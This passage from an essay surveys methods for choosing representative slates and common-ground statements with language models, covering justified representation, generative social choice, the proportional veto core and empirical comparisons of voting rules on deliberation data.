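Aziz and colleagues proposed the basic definition, called justified representation, in 2017 for elections in which voters may approve as many candidates as they like. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) restates it for opinions. Suppose n people approve or disapprove of statements, and the slate has room for k of them. The slate satisfies justified representation if every group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement includes at least one person who approves of a statement on the slate.

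The threshold n/k is the number of people per place. In the example of the hundred people, with three places, it is 33.3, so a group needs at least 34 members. Group B just qualifies, because it has 34 members and they all approve S3. Group C has only 14 members, so as a group they have no claim to a place.

This is a weak standard. The slate S2, S3 and S4 passes, although it omits the majority's favourite, S1, and 26 people approve nothing on it. Half of the 52 people in group A also approve S2, so any 34 of them include at least eight who approve it, and the standard requires only one. Any slate that includes S2 passes, even if the other two statements are nonsense, because S2 leaves no like-minded group of more than 26 people without a statement they approve. Hafid and colleagues describe the same problem when a mediator has to pick seven opinions. Two very popular ones may satisfy the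 standard, and the other five can be anything.

### The balanced version

Fish and colleagues illustrate another weakness of justified representation with an example of three people and a slate of three statements. Two of the people approve statements P and P′, and the third approves Q and Q′. The slate P, Q, Q′ satisfies justified representation because everyone approves something on it, but it includes only one statement approved by two thirds of the people and two approved by the remaining third.

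Their remedy, balanced justified representation, starts by matching people to statements, with n/k people (rounded up or down) for each statement. A group then has a valid complaint if

- it has at least n/k members,
- all of them would rate some statement, whether or not it is on the slate, at a certain level or higher, and
- all of them rate the statements they were matched with below that level.

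A slate passes if people can be matched to its items so that no group has a valid complaint. The slate P, Q, Q′ fails because one of the two people who like P must be matched to Q or Q′, and with three people and three places, one person is a large enough group to complain.

The definition uses ratings, so it can account for how well a statement fits. Suppose each of the hundred people gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second, 1 to their third and 0 to their last. The slate S2, S3, S4 then fails, because all 52 members of group A give S1 a 3 and rate nothing on the slate above 2. With yes-or-no approvals, the same slate passes the balanced test. A mediator that asks people only whether they approve can therefore leave out a majority's favourite and still meet the standard.

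Later papers use the name "balanced justified representation" for a slightly different property. Hafid and colleagues work with yes-or-no approvals and require that, if all members of a large enough group approve of the same statement, at least one of them be matched with it, even if they all approve of the statements they have. The slate S2, S3, S4 fails their version because nobody can be matched with S1. A claim that a slate has "balanced justified representation" therefore needs a note of which definition it meets.

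All versions of the balanced standard assume that each person is represented by one statement. Suppose a slate has room for two statements and must represent two people. Each person has a detailed statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and there are two general statements that both rate 2. Some older and stronger standards add up a person's ratings across the whole slate, so they favour the two general statements, which are worth 4 to each person. The balanced standard requires the two detailed ones. Fish and colleagues consider that slate better because it reflects each person's opinion more precisely, although it contains no statement that both people support.

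### How generative social choice builds a slate

Generative social choice is Fish and colleagues' method for letting a language model write the candidates without giving up a formal guarantee. It works as follows:

1. Participants answer open questions in their own words and rate a few example statements.
2. A language model writes a statement for some group of n/k people, aiming to make the least satisfied member of that group as satisfied as possible. Choosing the group is part of the task.
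3. A language model predicts how each participant would rate the new statement.
4. The process puts the statement on the slate, matches it with the n/k people who have the highest predicted ratings, and removes those people.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with whoever remains until the slate is full.

With the hundred people and the points above, S1 and S3 tie for first place, since each is the favourite of at least 34 people. If the process takes S3 first, it removes the 34 members of B. It then takes S1 and removes 33 members of A, which leaves 19 people from A and 14 from C. The last place has to serve all 33 of them. A's members rank S4 last and C's rank S1 last, but everyone ranks S2 second, so S2 gets the place. The resulting slate is S1, S2, S3, whereas the slate that gives the most people something they approve is S1, S3, S4. The proportional method therefore doesn't always give each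 camp its own statement, and here the smallest camp's favourite loses its place to the compromise.

To prove that this process meets the balanced standard, suppose a group of at least n/k people would all rate some statement X at 5 or more. At the start of the first round that removes any of them, the whole group is still waiting, so the model could write X and satisfy n/k people at level 5. Whatever it writes must do at least as well for the people removed in that round. At least one of those people belongs to the group and now has a statement they rate 5 or more, so the group has no valid complaint. The proof covers every statement that anyone could write, not just those that somebody posted.

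Proportional coverage assumes a model that always finds the best statement and predicts every rating correctly. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was poor at working out which people could agree on something and much better at writing a statement for people already known to be similar. So they used a clustering program to pick the groups, had the model write several candidate statements, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings.

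The model also has to consider everyone's opinions at once, which is impossible for a whole country. Fish and colleagues prove that if it can consider the opinions of only somewhat fewer than n/k people at a time, no process can guarantee even the basic standard. Their proof assumes that every small set of people has a statement that only they like. Real opinions are probably more orderly, in which case the model can read a random sample whose size does not depend on the number of participants.

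### Two pilots

In the first pilot, in November 2023, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The process turned the answers into five statements, mostly about privacy, users' control and truthfulness. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to make the ratings of the assigned statements as high as possible overall. Of the 100, 75 said their statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

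Fish and colleagues looked at why the other seven were dissatisfied. Four didn't trust companies to respect privacy choices or keep data safe, for instance, and three thought the benefits of using all available data might outweigh the risks to privacy. Because these people were few and their reasons varied, the standard gives them no claim, and Fish and colleagues see no reason to doubt that the slate is representative. They are correct by the definition, but the definition allows a slate to count as representative even when it represents seven people badly.

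The second pilot, on abortion, again used one sample of 100 to produce the slate and another to rate it. This time the scale had seven levels, from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6). Three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but also support for legal access in cases of special hardship. The average rating was 5.31. "Exceptionally" was chosen by 54 people and "excellently" by 30, and only one person chose a level below "well".

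These ratings are high for such a divisive topic largely because each person rated only the statement that suited them, of the slate's five. Their average rating for all the statements in the survey was 2.74. A baseline slate scored nearly as high, at 5.15. Fish and colleagues also checked whether enough people would have preferred a statement from the other slate to form a valid complaint, which requires 20 people. The largest group they found against their own slate had five members, who wanted abortion to be a crime in all cases, and the largest against the baseline had nine. The generated slate did better, but this test, which covered only a handful of alternatives, did not show either slate breaking the standard.

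*The Deliberative Deficit* objects that the method depends on predicting what people would think of new statements, and that language models do this weakly, especially on the contested topics where a slate would be most useful. The abortion data give some grounds for optimism. The model's predictions of unseen ratings were off by 0.93 levels on average, and when two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7 percent of the time. It did almost as well (83.3 percent) when both ratings were for the same statement, so its accuracy did not come only from predicting which statements were popular. But it had each person's long written answers and four of their other ratings, which few public consultations would collect.

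Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that doesn't require trusting the predictions. Participants would vote on the slate and on one another's statements, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement gave a large enough group a valid complaint. If one did, the organisers could instead choose a slate from the statements that people had voted on.

### How long should the slate be?

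Somebody has to choose k, and k determines how large a group must be to count. For the hundred people, justified representation gives these results:

| Places on the slate | People needed for a claim | Groups with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 50 | A |
| 3 | 34 | A and B |
| 7 | 15 | A and B |
| 8 | 13 | A, B and C |

Group C's opinions are the same in the last two rows. Its members gain a right to representation because an organiser decided that readers could manage eight statements rather than seven. A designer could therefore keep a small group off the slate by arguing that a shorter slate is easier to read.

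The choice of k can also change which method looks best. Hafid and colleagues compared several methods on dialogues in which up to about 300 Americans per question discussed the right to protest. On the more controversial questions, five opinions picked at random left over 20 percent of people with nothing they approved. With slates of two or three, the researchers' own method, which combines the balanced standard with variety, usually left out the fewest people. With somewhat longer slates, a method that aimed only for variety could beat both ordinary justified representation and the balanced version. They also found that a longer slate need not contain the shorter one, so adding a place can remove a statement that was already included.

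*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* replaces the number of places with a budget of words. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia let a group making up a tenth of the participants control a tenth of the words, and the process determines how many statements to write. With 100 people and 100 words, group C could use 14 words, enough for "Keep 30 mph, but close the school road at drop-off times".

This budget removes the sharp cut-off, because a small group can have a short statement. It also requires more supporters for opinions that take more words to state. "Lower the limit" needs three supporters, while a position with two conditions and an exception might need thirty. This favors people with simple views, and whoever sets the budget still decides how much detail a minority can include.

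The other change is a guarantee that holds despite errors. Suppose every predicted rating is within one point of the truth, and the model always finds a statement with at least 80 percent of the support the best one would have. The process then still protects any group that is 25 percent larger than the usual threshold and whose members are all missing out by more than two points. This is much better than no guarantee, but two points is a large gap on a six-point scale. The one-point limit must also hold for every prediction, and the average error of 0.93 in the abortion data allows many errors larger than one.

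Boehmer and colleagues tested their program on three sets of drug reviews, with 80 reviewers each, and on comments by 41 people about how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its slates averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale of 1 to 6, while the alternatives averaged between 2.5 and 3.3. One alternative produced slates of five statements of any length, which did worse even though they were two to three times as long as the program's. Boehmer and colleagues think that five statements were too few to cover the range of opinion.

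However, a language model gave all of these ratings, and no reviewer or resident saw a slate. By those ratings, Boehmer and colleagues' slates came closer to proportionality than the others but did not fully achieve it, since between 5 and 19 percent of the alternative statements they sampled would have given some group a valid complaint.

### Why proportion to numbers?

Proportional coverage assumes that a slate can legitimately represent a divided population only if each group's share of the slate matches its share of the population. A majority may therefore fill most of the slate, but not all of it.

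The philosopher John Stuart Mill made a famous case for proportional representation in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He feared "class legislation", in which a majority drawn from a single class makes laws in its own interest. The chapter *Of True and False Democracy* recommends a voting system that would give every minority seats in proportion to its numbers, if it was large enough to be entitled to one. Each member of parliament would speak for a "unanimous constituency" of a fixed size, perhaps a thousand or ten thousand electors, all of whom had chosen that member.

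Mill's quota plays the same role as n/k, and his unanimous constituency closely resembles the group that a mediator matches with a statement. But Mill saw a separate advantage in nobody having a representative they had not chosen. In generative social choice, a program chooses which statement represents each person. The people whose opinions went into the pilots' slates never saw the statements that were supposed to represent them, and the last group matched may just be the people left over, like the 19 members of A and 14 members of C who share S2. A vote on the finished slate would restore some of the choice Mill valued.

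More recently, Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majoritarianism conflicts with political equality, one of democracy's basic commitments, and cannot explain the inequality that persistent minorities face. A proportional slate always includes such a minority if it is large enough.

Group size may not be the right measure. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that people should have power in proportion to their stakes in a decision. Equal voting power is then a special case, suitable when everyone's stakes are roughly equal, as they arguably are in a general election. Feeling strongly about a decision is not enough to justify more power, because stakes depend on more than subjective preference.

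Suppose the 14 people in group C are the only ones whose children walk to the school. They are too few to have a claim on a slate of three, but they may have the strongest claim of anyone if stakes count. Justified representation counts each person once, so it assumes either that stakes are equal or that differences in stakes shouldn't matter.

The second assumption is easier to defend than it may seem. Weighting votes by stakes would require somebody to measure the stakes, and drivers, parents and shopkeepers would all have reason to inflate theirs. People also disagree about how to turn stakes into votes. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby think that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting votes is open to serious objections, and they defend another. Counting heads may be the fairest measure that people can agree on, but it is still a choice, and it fits a national survey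 about chatbots better than a consultation about one street.

### Counting people or counting factions

"Coverage" has a different meaning in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026). Gudiño-Rosero used Swiss lawmakers' votes and speeches to build language-model agents that represented them, and had each party's agents rate statements on the party's behalf. A program sorted the lawmakers into factions by their votes. A faction counts as covered if its average rating for the statement is at least 3.75 out of 5, and the coverage score is the share of factions covered.

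In Gudiño-Rosero's illustration, a party has factions of five, four, two and two members, and a statement covers the two largest. It scores 0.5, although those factions contain nine of the 13 members. A statement that covered only the two smallest factions, which have four members in total, would also score 0.5.

This measure suits its purpose of showing how much of a party's internal variety a statement reflects. Someone who wants to hear every argument before deciding has little reason to care how many people hold each one. The measure is much harder to accept as a test of whether a text may speak for the party. The score also depends, as with bridging, on how the program divides people into factions. If it split the faction of five into two, both satisfied with the first statement, that statement's score would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 without anybody changing their mind.

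Justified representation avoids this problem because it needs no list of factions. Any set of people who support the same statement counts as a group, and a person can belong to several groups. This is also an advantage over bridging with named groups. But justified representation ignores any faction smaller than n/k, whereas a count of factions would give that faction the same weight as the largest.

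### Does a slate harden camps or put off the decision?

Critics often say that proportional parliaments reward politicians for cultivating their own supporters, and the same worry applies to slates. If people get a place by gathering n/k people around a distinctive statement, nobody gains by looking for words that others could accept. In the example of two people with two places, the balanced standard rules out the pair of statements that both people would have found fairly good.

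The process can still pick common ground, as it did with S2, and its groups last only for one consultation. A resident can side with the drivers on parking and with the parents on the speed limit. Neither pilot tested whether reading a slate makes people more or less hostile to one another. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) lists how people learn and persuade among the topics that such tools have yet to explore. A method that takes opinions as given cannot reward a participant for changing somebody's mind.

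The best reply is that an honest report will show where people disagree. A single statement on abortion would have to leave out one side or be vague. The pilot's slate has three pro-choice statements, one pro-life statement and one in between, which roughly fits a poll in which 63 percent of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

This reply supports the balanced standard more than the basic one. Boehmer and colleagues imagine nine people who hold one opinion and a tenth who holds the opposite. A slate that gives both opinions equal space satisfies the basic standard, but they call it "highly misleading". Even a balanced slate can mislead readers who don't know that each statement stands for an equal share of people, or who take the absence of S4 to mean that nobody wanted it. Printing the number of people who approve each statement, and the number who approve none,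 would help both kinds of reader.

A slate that represents opinion honestly still doesn't decide what a speed limit should be. Mill wanted seats in parliament allocated proportionally, but its members would then debate and pass laws by majority vote. A slate has no such second stage. A council can read five statements and adopt the one it already preferred, and a minority whose view was on the slate has no ground for complaint under any of these definitions. Boehmer and colleagues intend their method only to inform decisions, which doesn't require a second stage.

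Proportional coverage assumes that the slate has more than one place. When a group must endorse a single text, such as a joint demand or a recommendation to a minister, the minimum size for a protected group, n/k (participants divided by places), equals n. Justified representation then protects only a group that includes everybody.

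## Can minorities be protected within a single statement?

A mediator that produces a single statement cannot give a minority a statement of its own, but it can give the minority some power to block the statements it likes least. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) describes one such procedure, proposed by the economist Dennis Mueller in 1978. Every voter proposes an option, and the status quo is added as another. The voters then take turns striking off the option they like least until one remains. Nobody gets their worst outcome, but the result can depend on who goes first, and the procedure needs exactly one more option than there are voters.

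Hervé Moulin, another economist, removed both limitations in 1981. Moulin specified which options a coalition of voters can block, and gave larger coalitions more blocking power. The options that no coalition can block form the proportional veto core, or veto core for short.

### Blocking power in proportion to size

A coalition can be any set of people. A coalition with a share t of the people blocks a statement if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − t of the alternatives to it. A coalition of 30 percent must therefore prefer more than 70 percent of the alternatives to the statement, while a coalition of 90 percent must prefer more than 10 percent.

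In the example of the hundred people, each of the four statements is 25 percent of the alternatives. Groups B and C together have 48 percent of the people, so they can block a statement if they both prefer more than 52 percent of the alternatives to it. Both rank S1 last, so they prefer 75 percent of the alternatives to it and block it, even though 52 people rank it first. Group A has 52 percent of the people, so it needs to prefer more than 48 percent of the alternatives. Its members prefer two statements (50 percent) to S3 and three (75 percent) to S4, so A blocks both.

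Only S2 is in the veto core. Each group prefers just one statement to it, or 25 percent of the alternatives, which is too few for even A to block it. The simple bridging rule also led to S2, but someone had to divide people into groups before applying it. The veto core doesn't require this step because it covers every possible coalition.

Small groups get little protection when there are few alternatives. To block a statement on its own, group C, with 14 percent of the people, would need to prefer more than 86 percent of the alternatives to it, which is impossible with only four. C avoids S1 because B also dislikes that statement.

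Moulin proved that at least one option always survives. He also proved that a rule that treats all voters alike cannot give coalitions more power than this without sometimes blocking every option. Suppose two people rank ten statements in opposite orders. Each can block their bottom four, leaving the two in the middle. If each could block five, nothing would be left.

On this view, a text may represent a group when no part of the group has a strong enough objection to it, even if it arouses little enthusiasm. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon similarly holds that acceptable principles are those that nobody could reasonably reject. But Scanlon asks whether the reasons for an objection are good ones, while the veto core depends only on how many people share the objection and how low they rank the statement, so people who rank a statement last out of prejudice can block it as effectively as people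 whom it would harm.

### From a short list to unlimited text

A language model can write a practically unlimited number of statements, so the share of alternatives that a group prefers can't be found by counting. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang) measures it by probability instead. If there is a 75 percent chance that B and C will prefer the model's next statement to S1, then they prefer 75 percent of the alternatives to S1.

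When the supply of statements is unlimited, the veto core can be empty. Suppose the statements are numbered and everyone prefers higher numbers. Whichever statement a mediator picks, everyone prefers the next one, so the whole group can block the choice. Chooi and colleagues therefore add slack, ε (epsilon), so that a coalition can block a statement only if its members all prefer more than 1 − t + ε of the alternatives. They rate each statement by the smallest ε at which no coalition can block it. This number, here called the blocking score, is 0 for a statement that needs no slack and higher for one that faces a stronger objection.

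| | Coalition with the strongest objection | Alternatives they all prefer | Blocking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | B and C (48%) | S2, S3, S4 (75%) | 0.23 |
| S2 | None | | 0 |
| S3 | A (52%) | S1, S2 (50%) | 0.02 |
| S4 | A and B (86%) | S2, S3 (50%) | 0.36 |

The score is the coalition's share plus the share of alternatives it prefers, minus 1. S3 is only just blocked. If two members of A joined B, A would have 50 percent of the people and would need to prefer more than half of the alternatives to block S3, so both S2 and S3 would be unblocked.

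To find a statement with a low score, Chooi and colleagues use a simple procedure:

1. A language model writes a number of statements.
2. A program picks a person at random and asks which of the remaining statements they like least.
3. The program removes that statement.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until one statement is left.

The number of statements and questions needed does not depend on the size of the population, but it is large. The formula in the proof requires about 10,800 statements and as many questions to be 95 percent sure of a score of 0.1 or lower. The first people asked would have to find their least favourite among thousands of texts. Comparing two statements at a time is easier for each person, but it would take tens of millions of comparisons. Chooi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no other method needs far fewer statements or questions. To get the guarantee,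 a mediator will therefore have to predict most of the answers, although much smaller samples may often work well enough.

### How the voting rules compared

Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on small samples of simulated people. Each run used 100 personas, invented profiles with details such as age, job, religion and politics. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, wrote one statement for each persona and then ranked all 100 statements as that persona would. The researchers did ten runs on each of six topics. The voting rules chose winners using only 20 personas and 20 statements at a time, but the researchers scored each winner against all 100 personas and all 100 statements.

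The veto rule in the test was veto by consumption, which Ianovski and Kondratev designed. All voters use up the statement at the bottom of their ranking at the same speed, then move on to the next one up, until only one statement is left. Unlike Mueller's procedure, it has no order of turns. These are the average blocking scores on three of the topics:

| | Abortion | Healthcare | Trust in US elections |
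|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| Instant runoff (repeatedly drops the statement with fewest first places) | 0.0203 | 0.0063 | 0.0050 |
| Plurality (most first places) | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0128 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0072 |

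As expected, a veto rule does best on a measure of how easily coalitions can veto the winner. On all six topics, plurality did worse than picking a statement at random. A statement can win under plurality because a small group ranks it first, even if most other people rank it near the bottom.

On abortion, the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, had an average score of 0.0108, about 13 times that of the veto rule. But this means that the strongest objection exceeded the threshold by only about one percentage point on average. Occasional bad results are a more serious problem. In the worst 1 percent of cases, the Schulze winner scored about 0.14 or higher, compared with about 0.02 for the veto rule. A group that uses a mediator once has more reason to worry about such cases than about the average.

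The instructions to the personas may also have made the rules look more alike than they are. Chooi and colleagues asked each persona for a "bridging statement" that aimed at common ground, so even a statement chosen at random usually scored well. They found the same order when they tested the rules on real rankings, including some from the Habermas Machine trials, so the order is more credible than the exact numbers.

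### Asking a language model for common ground

A designer could skip the voting rule and ask a language model to write a statement of common ground. Chooi and colleagues tried this with four amounts of information, first with the mixed population and then with only progressive or only conservative personas.

| Information given to the model | Abortion, mixed voters | Abortion, progressive voters | Abortion, conservative voters |
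|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.0103 | 0.0185 | 0.2775 |
| Topic and 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0095 | 0.2313 |
| Topic, 20 statements and 20 voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0055 | 0.1980 |
| Topic and descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.0058 | 0.1065 |
| *For comparison: veto by consumption* | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0013 |
| *For comparison: random statement from another persona* | 0.0700 | 0.2205 | 0.1360 |

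With mixed voters, the model did well on abortion even when given only the topic. Chooi and colleagues conclude that a language model's idea of common ground fits the veto core well. That conclusion seems too generous for some of the other topics, since even with the voters' rankings, the model beat the Schulze method on only two of the six, abortion and policing.

With conservative voters, three of the four versions did worse on abortion than a random statement. Chooi and colleagues suggest that companies train their models to suit the general population, which makes them a poor fit for a group that leans one way. But the progressive groups also leaned one way, and the model's scores for them stayed low, so its default middle ground on abortion seems to have been closer to the progressive position. Newer models may lean differently, but a designer who relies on the model's judgement would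 have to check.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test in which language models summarised 1,000 Americans' answers to a question about tariffs and 1,000 answers to a question about how AI changes life. Every model's summaries represented people who considered their own opinion a minority view less well than they represented everyone else.

### Do simulated minorities behave like real ones?

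GPT-5-mini wrote the statements in the voting experiment and also ranked them as each persona. When Chooi and colleagues asked for a full ranking of 100 statements at once, the model often followed the order in which they appeared. Asking repeatedly for the top ten and bottom ten of the remaining statements largely fixed this. But even without this fault, the model's rankings could differ from those real people would give.

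Simulated people tend to be too predictable. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared persona simulations with real respondents across three model families and three surveys. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones, and simulated members of the same party differed less from one another than real members did. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which tested GPT-5-mini among other models, found that simulated answers varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for real people. It concludes that the evidence does not support using simulated respondents to stand in for particular individuals.

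This matters for the veto core because a coalition can block a statement only if all its members prefer the same large set of alternatives. If simulated conservatives agree with one another more than real ones do, the experiment contains more united coalitions than a real town would, and it may exaggerate how often a voting rule overrides such a coalition. It probably also leaves out minorities that cut across parties, such as religious progressives who oppose abortion. The experiment shows how the rules behave when people divide into clear camps, but it is weak evidence about how well a mediator would protect an unusual group of real people.

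### Who sets the share of alternatives?

The guarantee depends on how likely the language model is to write each statement, because these probabilities determine how much each coalition can block. In the running example, the four statements were equally likely. Suppose instead that each of the hundred people submits their favourite. S1 then makes up 52 percent of the alternatives, S3 34 percent and S4 14 percent, while nobody submits S2.

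B and C now prefer only 48 percent of the alternatives to S1. They need more than 52 percent to block it, so they no longer can. If a mediator adds S2 as a compromise, group A blocks it, because A needs to prefer more than 48 percent of the alternatives to S2, and S1 alone makes up 52 percent. S1, the majority's favourite, is now the only statement that no group can block, although nobody's ranking has changed. The result switches from S2 to S1 once S1 makes up more than 48 percent of the alternatives.

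This is a serious problem for a method meant to restrain majorities. Chooi and colleagues defined the alternatives in their experiment in much the same way, by taking one statement from each persona. If a united majority fills more than half the list with statements it prefers to all others, it can block the rest. The instruction to write bridging statements presumably made this less likely. If so, some of the protection for minorities came from the prompt rather than the voting rule.

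The same dependence explains the dispute over clones. In Chooi and colleagues' case of 99 neutral statements and one insult, the Schulze method ignores copies, so a slight majority can choose the insult. Under the veto core, the insult's opponents prefer 99 percent of the alternatives to it, so any group of them larger than 1 percent of the people can block it.

If a badly trained model writes the insult 99 times and the neutral statement once, the insult's opponents prefer only 1 percent of the alternatives to it, so they cannot block it even if they are 49 percent of the people. The slight majority, however, can block the neutral statement. The Schulze method would also choose the insult, so the veto core no longer protects the minority better than Schulze does. Counting copies therefore protects a minority only from statements that the model rarely writes, whereas ignoring them prevents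 the model from changing the result by repeating itself.

Chooi and colleagues discuss several ways of setting the probabilities. A designer could use a base model, one not yet trained to be an assistant, because such models seem to be more politically moderate. The designer could also train a model specifically to be neutral, though somebody would have to decide what neutral means. Or the probabilities could reflect how much people like each statement, which would make popular statements harder to block and restore some of the majority's advantage.

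Making every possible text equally likely would be a poor way to avoid the choice, because most possible texts are irrelevant to any question a town would ask. A coalition's power would depend on how its members rank thousands of statements that nobody would seriously propose.

### The pull towards inoffensive text

A statement stays in the veto core if it is not too near the bottom of too many rankings, which suggests that bland statements should do well. The rule offers some protection against this, because nine in ten residents can block "We should make our streets safer" if they all prefer the same alternatives to it and those make up more than 10 percent of the total. A platitude is most likely to survive when people dislike it but cannot agree on what would be better.

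*The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example in which this happens with three voters and four options.

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | **b** | **c** | a | d |
| Voter 2 | **b** | **d** | a | c |
| Voter 3 | **c** | **d** | a | b |

Each voter approves only the two options in bold. With four options, a single voter can block the one they rank last, so b, c and d are all blocked. Only option a remains, although nobody approves it and two of the three voters approve each of the others. The problem arises because rankings cannot show that everyone finds option a unacceptable.

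Recording approvals as well as rankings helps only partly. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* tests a version of the veto core in which voters cannot help block an option they approve of. In survey data on nine real elections, the least popular option to survive typically had the approval of only 4 percent of voters.

The paper therefore proposes an approval-weighted veto core, which divides a coalition's size by the number of people who approve the option rather than by the number of voters. Coalitions get more power against unpopular options, and no option survives without the approval of at least half the voters. In the example of the hundred people, S2 has 50 approvals and just passes. If one of those 50 people withdrew their approval, no option would survive and the mediator would have no statement to publish. That may accurately reflect a divided group, but an organiser who needs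 a text would have to accept less support or weaker protection for minorities.

*k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a family of voting rules in which raising one number, k, gradually increases the protection of minorities. Ianovski and Kondratev think the right amount of protection depends on the decision. In their example, 60 people rank three options a, b, c, and 40 rank them b, c, a. The veto core selects b, which is sensible if the options are meeting times, because most people could presumably attend at b, while a would leave the hall half empty. If the options are candidates for president, there is a strong case for a, because 60 percent of the public would constantly oppose b.

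The veto core can also leave many options to choose from. Ianovski and Kondratev show that when many voters rank a few options at random, the core contains about half of them on average. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the option in the core with the highest Borda count. The veto core then only excludes statements, and the final choice depends on the Borda count, which has its own assumptions.

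### Fairness before the draw

Blair and Larson offer a different kind of guarantee, which applies to a lottery over statements rather than to any one statement. They choose the probabilities that maximise the product of everybody's expected satisfaction. They then prove that no coalition would do better with a gamble that gave it its own choice of statement with a probability proportional to its size. This is the gamble from which some voters in their simulation stood to gain.

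If each of the hundred people cared only about their favourite, this lottery would publish S1 with 52 percent probability, S3 with 34 percent and S4 with 14 percent. If they instead valued their first to fourth choices at 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, it would publish S2 every time. The lottery therefore selects a compromise when people like it enough. It also partly avoids the problem of comparing one person's feelings with another's, because doubling all of one person's points does not change the probabilities.

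But when the lottery does mix statements, only one is published, and everyone who dislikes it has to live with it. A fair chance beforehand may satisfy a group that uses the mediator every week, since luck tends to even out. It offers much less to group C if the mediator writes one statement about one road.

The lottery is also hard to run, because a program would have to consider every text it might produce. Blair and Larson tested the guarantee on artificial texts with four steps and three options at each, which makes only 81 texts. Grouping words into larger chunks makes longer texts manageable, but it excludes some texts, possibly including excellent compromises, and the guarantee covers only the rest. Satisfaction is estimated from a language model's probabilities, and in a test with 42 people, these estimates had a fairly low correlation with their real ratings.

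Blair and Larson have no such guarantee for a single statement and use the minimum rule instead. Their program searches several words ahead to avoid choosing noncommittal wording too early. The minimum rule can protect even a minority of one, whereas under the veto core, one person in a hundred can block only statements in the bottom 1 percent of their ranking.

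## How much does the choice of objective change the result?

Several researchers have applied different rules to the same real opinions. The results differ less than in the example of the hundred people, which was invented and so could be designed to make the choice of objective look decisive. On divided questions, though, the choice still affects whose views are represented.

### Choosing opinions about protest

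The dialogues about the right to protest that Hafid and colleagues used took place on Remesh, which predicts missing votes. The researchers turned its predictions into approvals and disapprovals, then had six rules choose slates of various lengths from the same opinions:

- Most approvals picks the opinions with the most supporters.
- Bridging picks the opinions with the highest minimum approval across political groups, from very liberal to very conservative.
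- Variety picks opinions so that everything left out resembles something on the slate, judging by who approves it.
- Three rules aim for justified representation. One uses the basic standard, one the balanced standard, and one, which the researchers designed, combines balance with variety.

On the more controversial questions, the winner depended on the measure.

| Measure | Best rule | Most approvals |
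|---|---|---|
| Share of people who approve nothing on the slate | Balance with variety, for slates of two or three | No better than a random slate, and sometimes worse |
| Agreement across political groups on at least one chosen opinion | Bridging | Similar to the justified representation rules |
| Coverage of the range of opinion | Variety | Worst at most slate lengths |
| Avoiding repetition within the slate | Variety | Tended to pick closely related opinions |

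Choosing the most popular statements can represent a group worse than choosing at random, because popular statements often share the same supporters. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine 60 people who approve one set of ten statements and 40 who approve a different ten. The ten most popular statements all come from the first set, so 40 people approve none of them. Ten statements drawn at random would almost certainly include some from each set.

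This also makes the success of the justified representation rules harder to interpret. Hafid and colleagues' program for the basic standard picks opinions until no large group has an unmet claim to representation, then fills the remaining places at random. If one or two opinions settle every claim on a slate of eight, most of the slate is chosen at random. Part of the program's advantage over popularity on longer slates may therefore come from random selection rather than from the guarantee of representation.

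Four of the six questions were "consensual", meaning that more than 95 percent of people approved of at least one of five opinions picked at random. Americans were more divided over what makes a protest appropriate than over what makes one inappropriate. Every rule did better on the consensual questions, especially variety and bridging, and a slate could represent most people even without a guarantee of representation. The ranking of the rules also changed in places. On longer slates, the two balanced rules covered the range of opinion less well than bridging or the basic standard did.

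To check that the results did not depend on Remesh's predictions, Hafid and colleagues repeated the test on 174 groups of five from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly, where members had rated one another's opinions. They could not test bridging, because the public data do not include political leanings. The justified representation rules again did well, except that choosing by most approvals left the fewest people out when the slate had a single place, which the researchers call unexpected.

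That result follows by definition, because with one place the opinion with the most approvals leaves the fewest people out. The justified representation programs instead look for an opinion that all five members approve and pick at random if there is none. With two or more places, the most-approvals rule did worse than every other rule. Hafid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a program to choose among five opinions, so the test is more a check on the method than a realistic case.

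### The price of guaranteeing representation

Revel and colleagues asked what a platform gives up by guaranteeing justified representation. The platform gives each comment a score, for popularity or civility perhaps, and wants the k comments with the highest total. The price of the guarantee is

price = highest total without the guarantee ÷ highest total with it

A price of 1 means that the guarantee costs nothing, and a price of 2 means that it halves the total.

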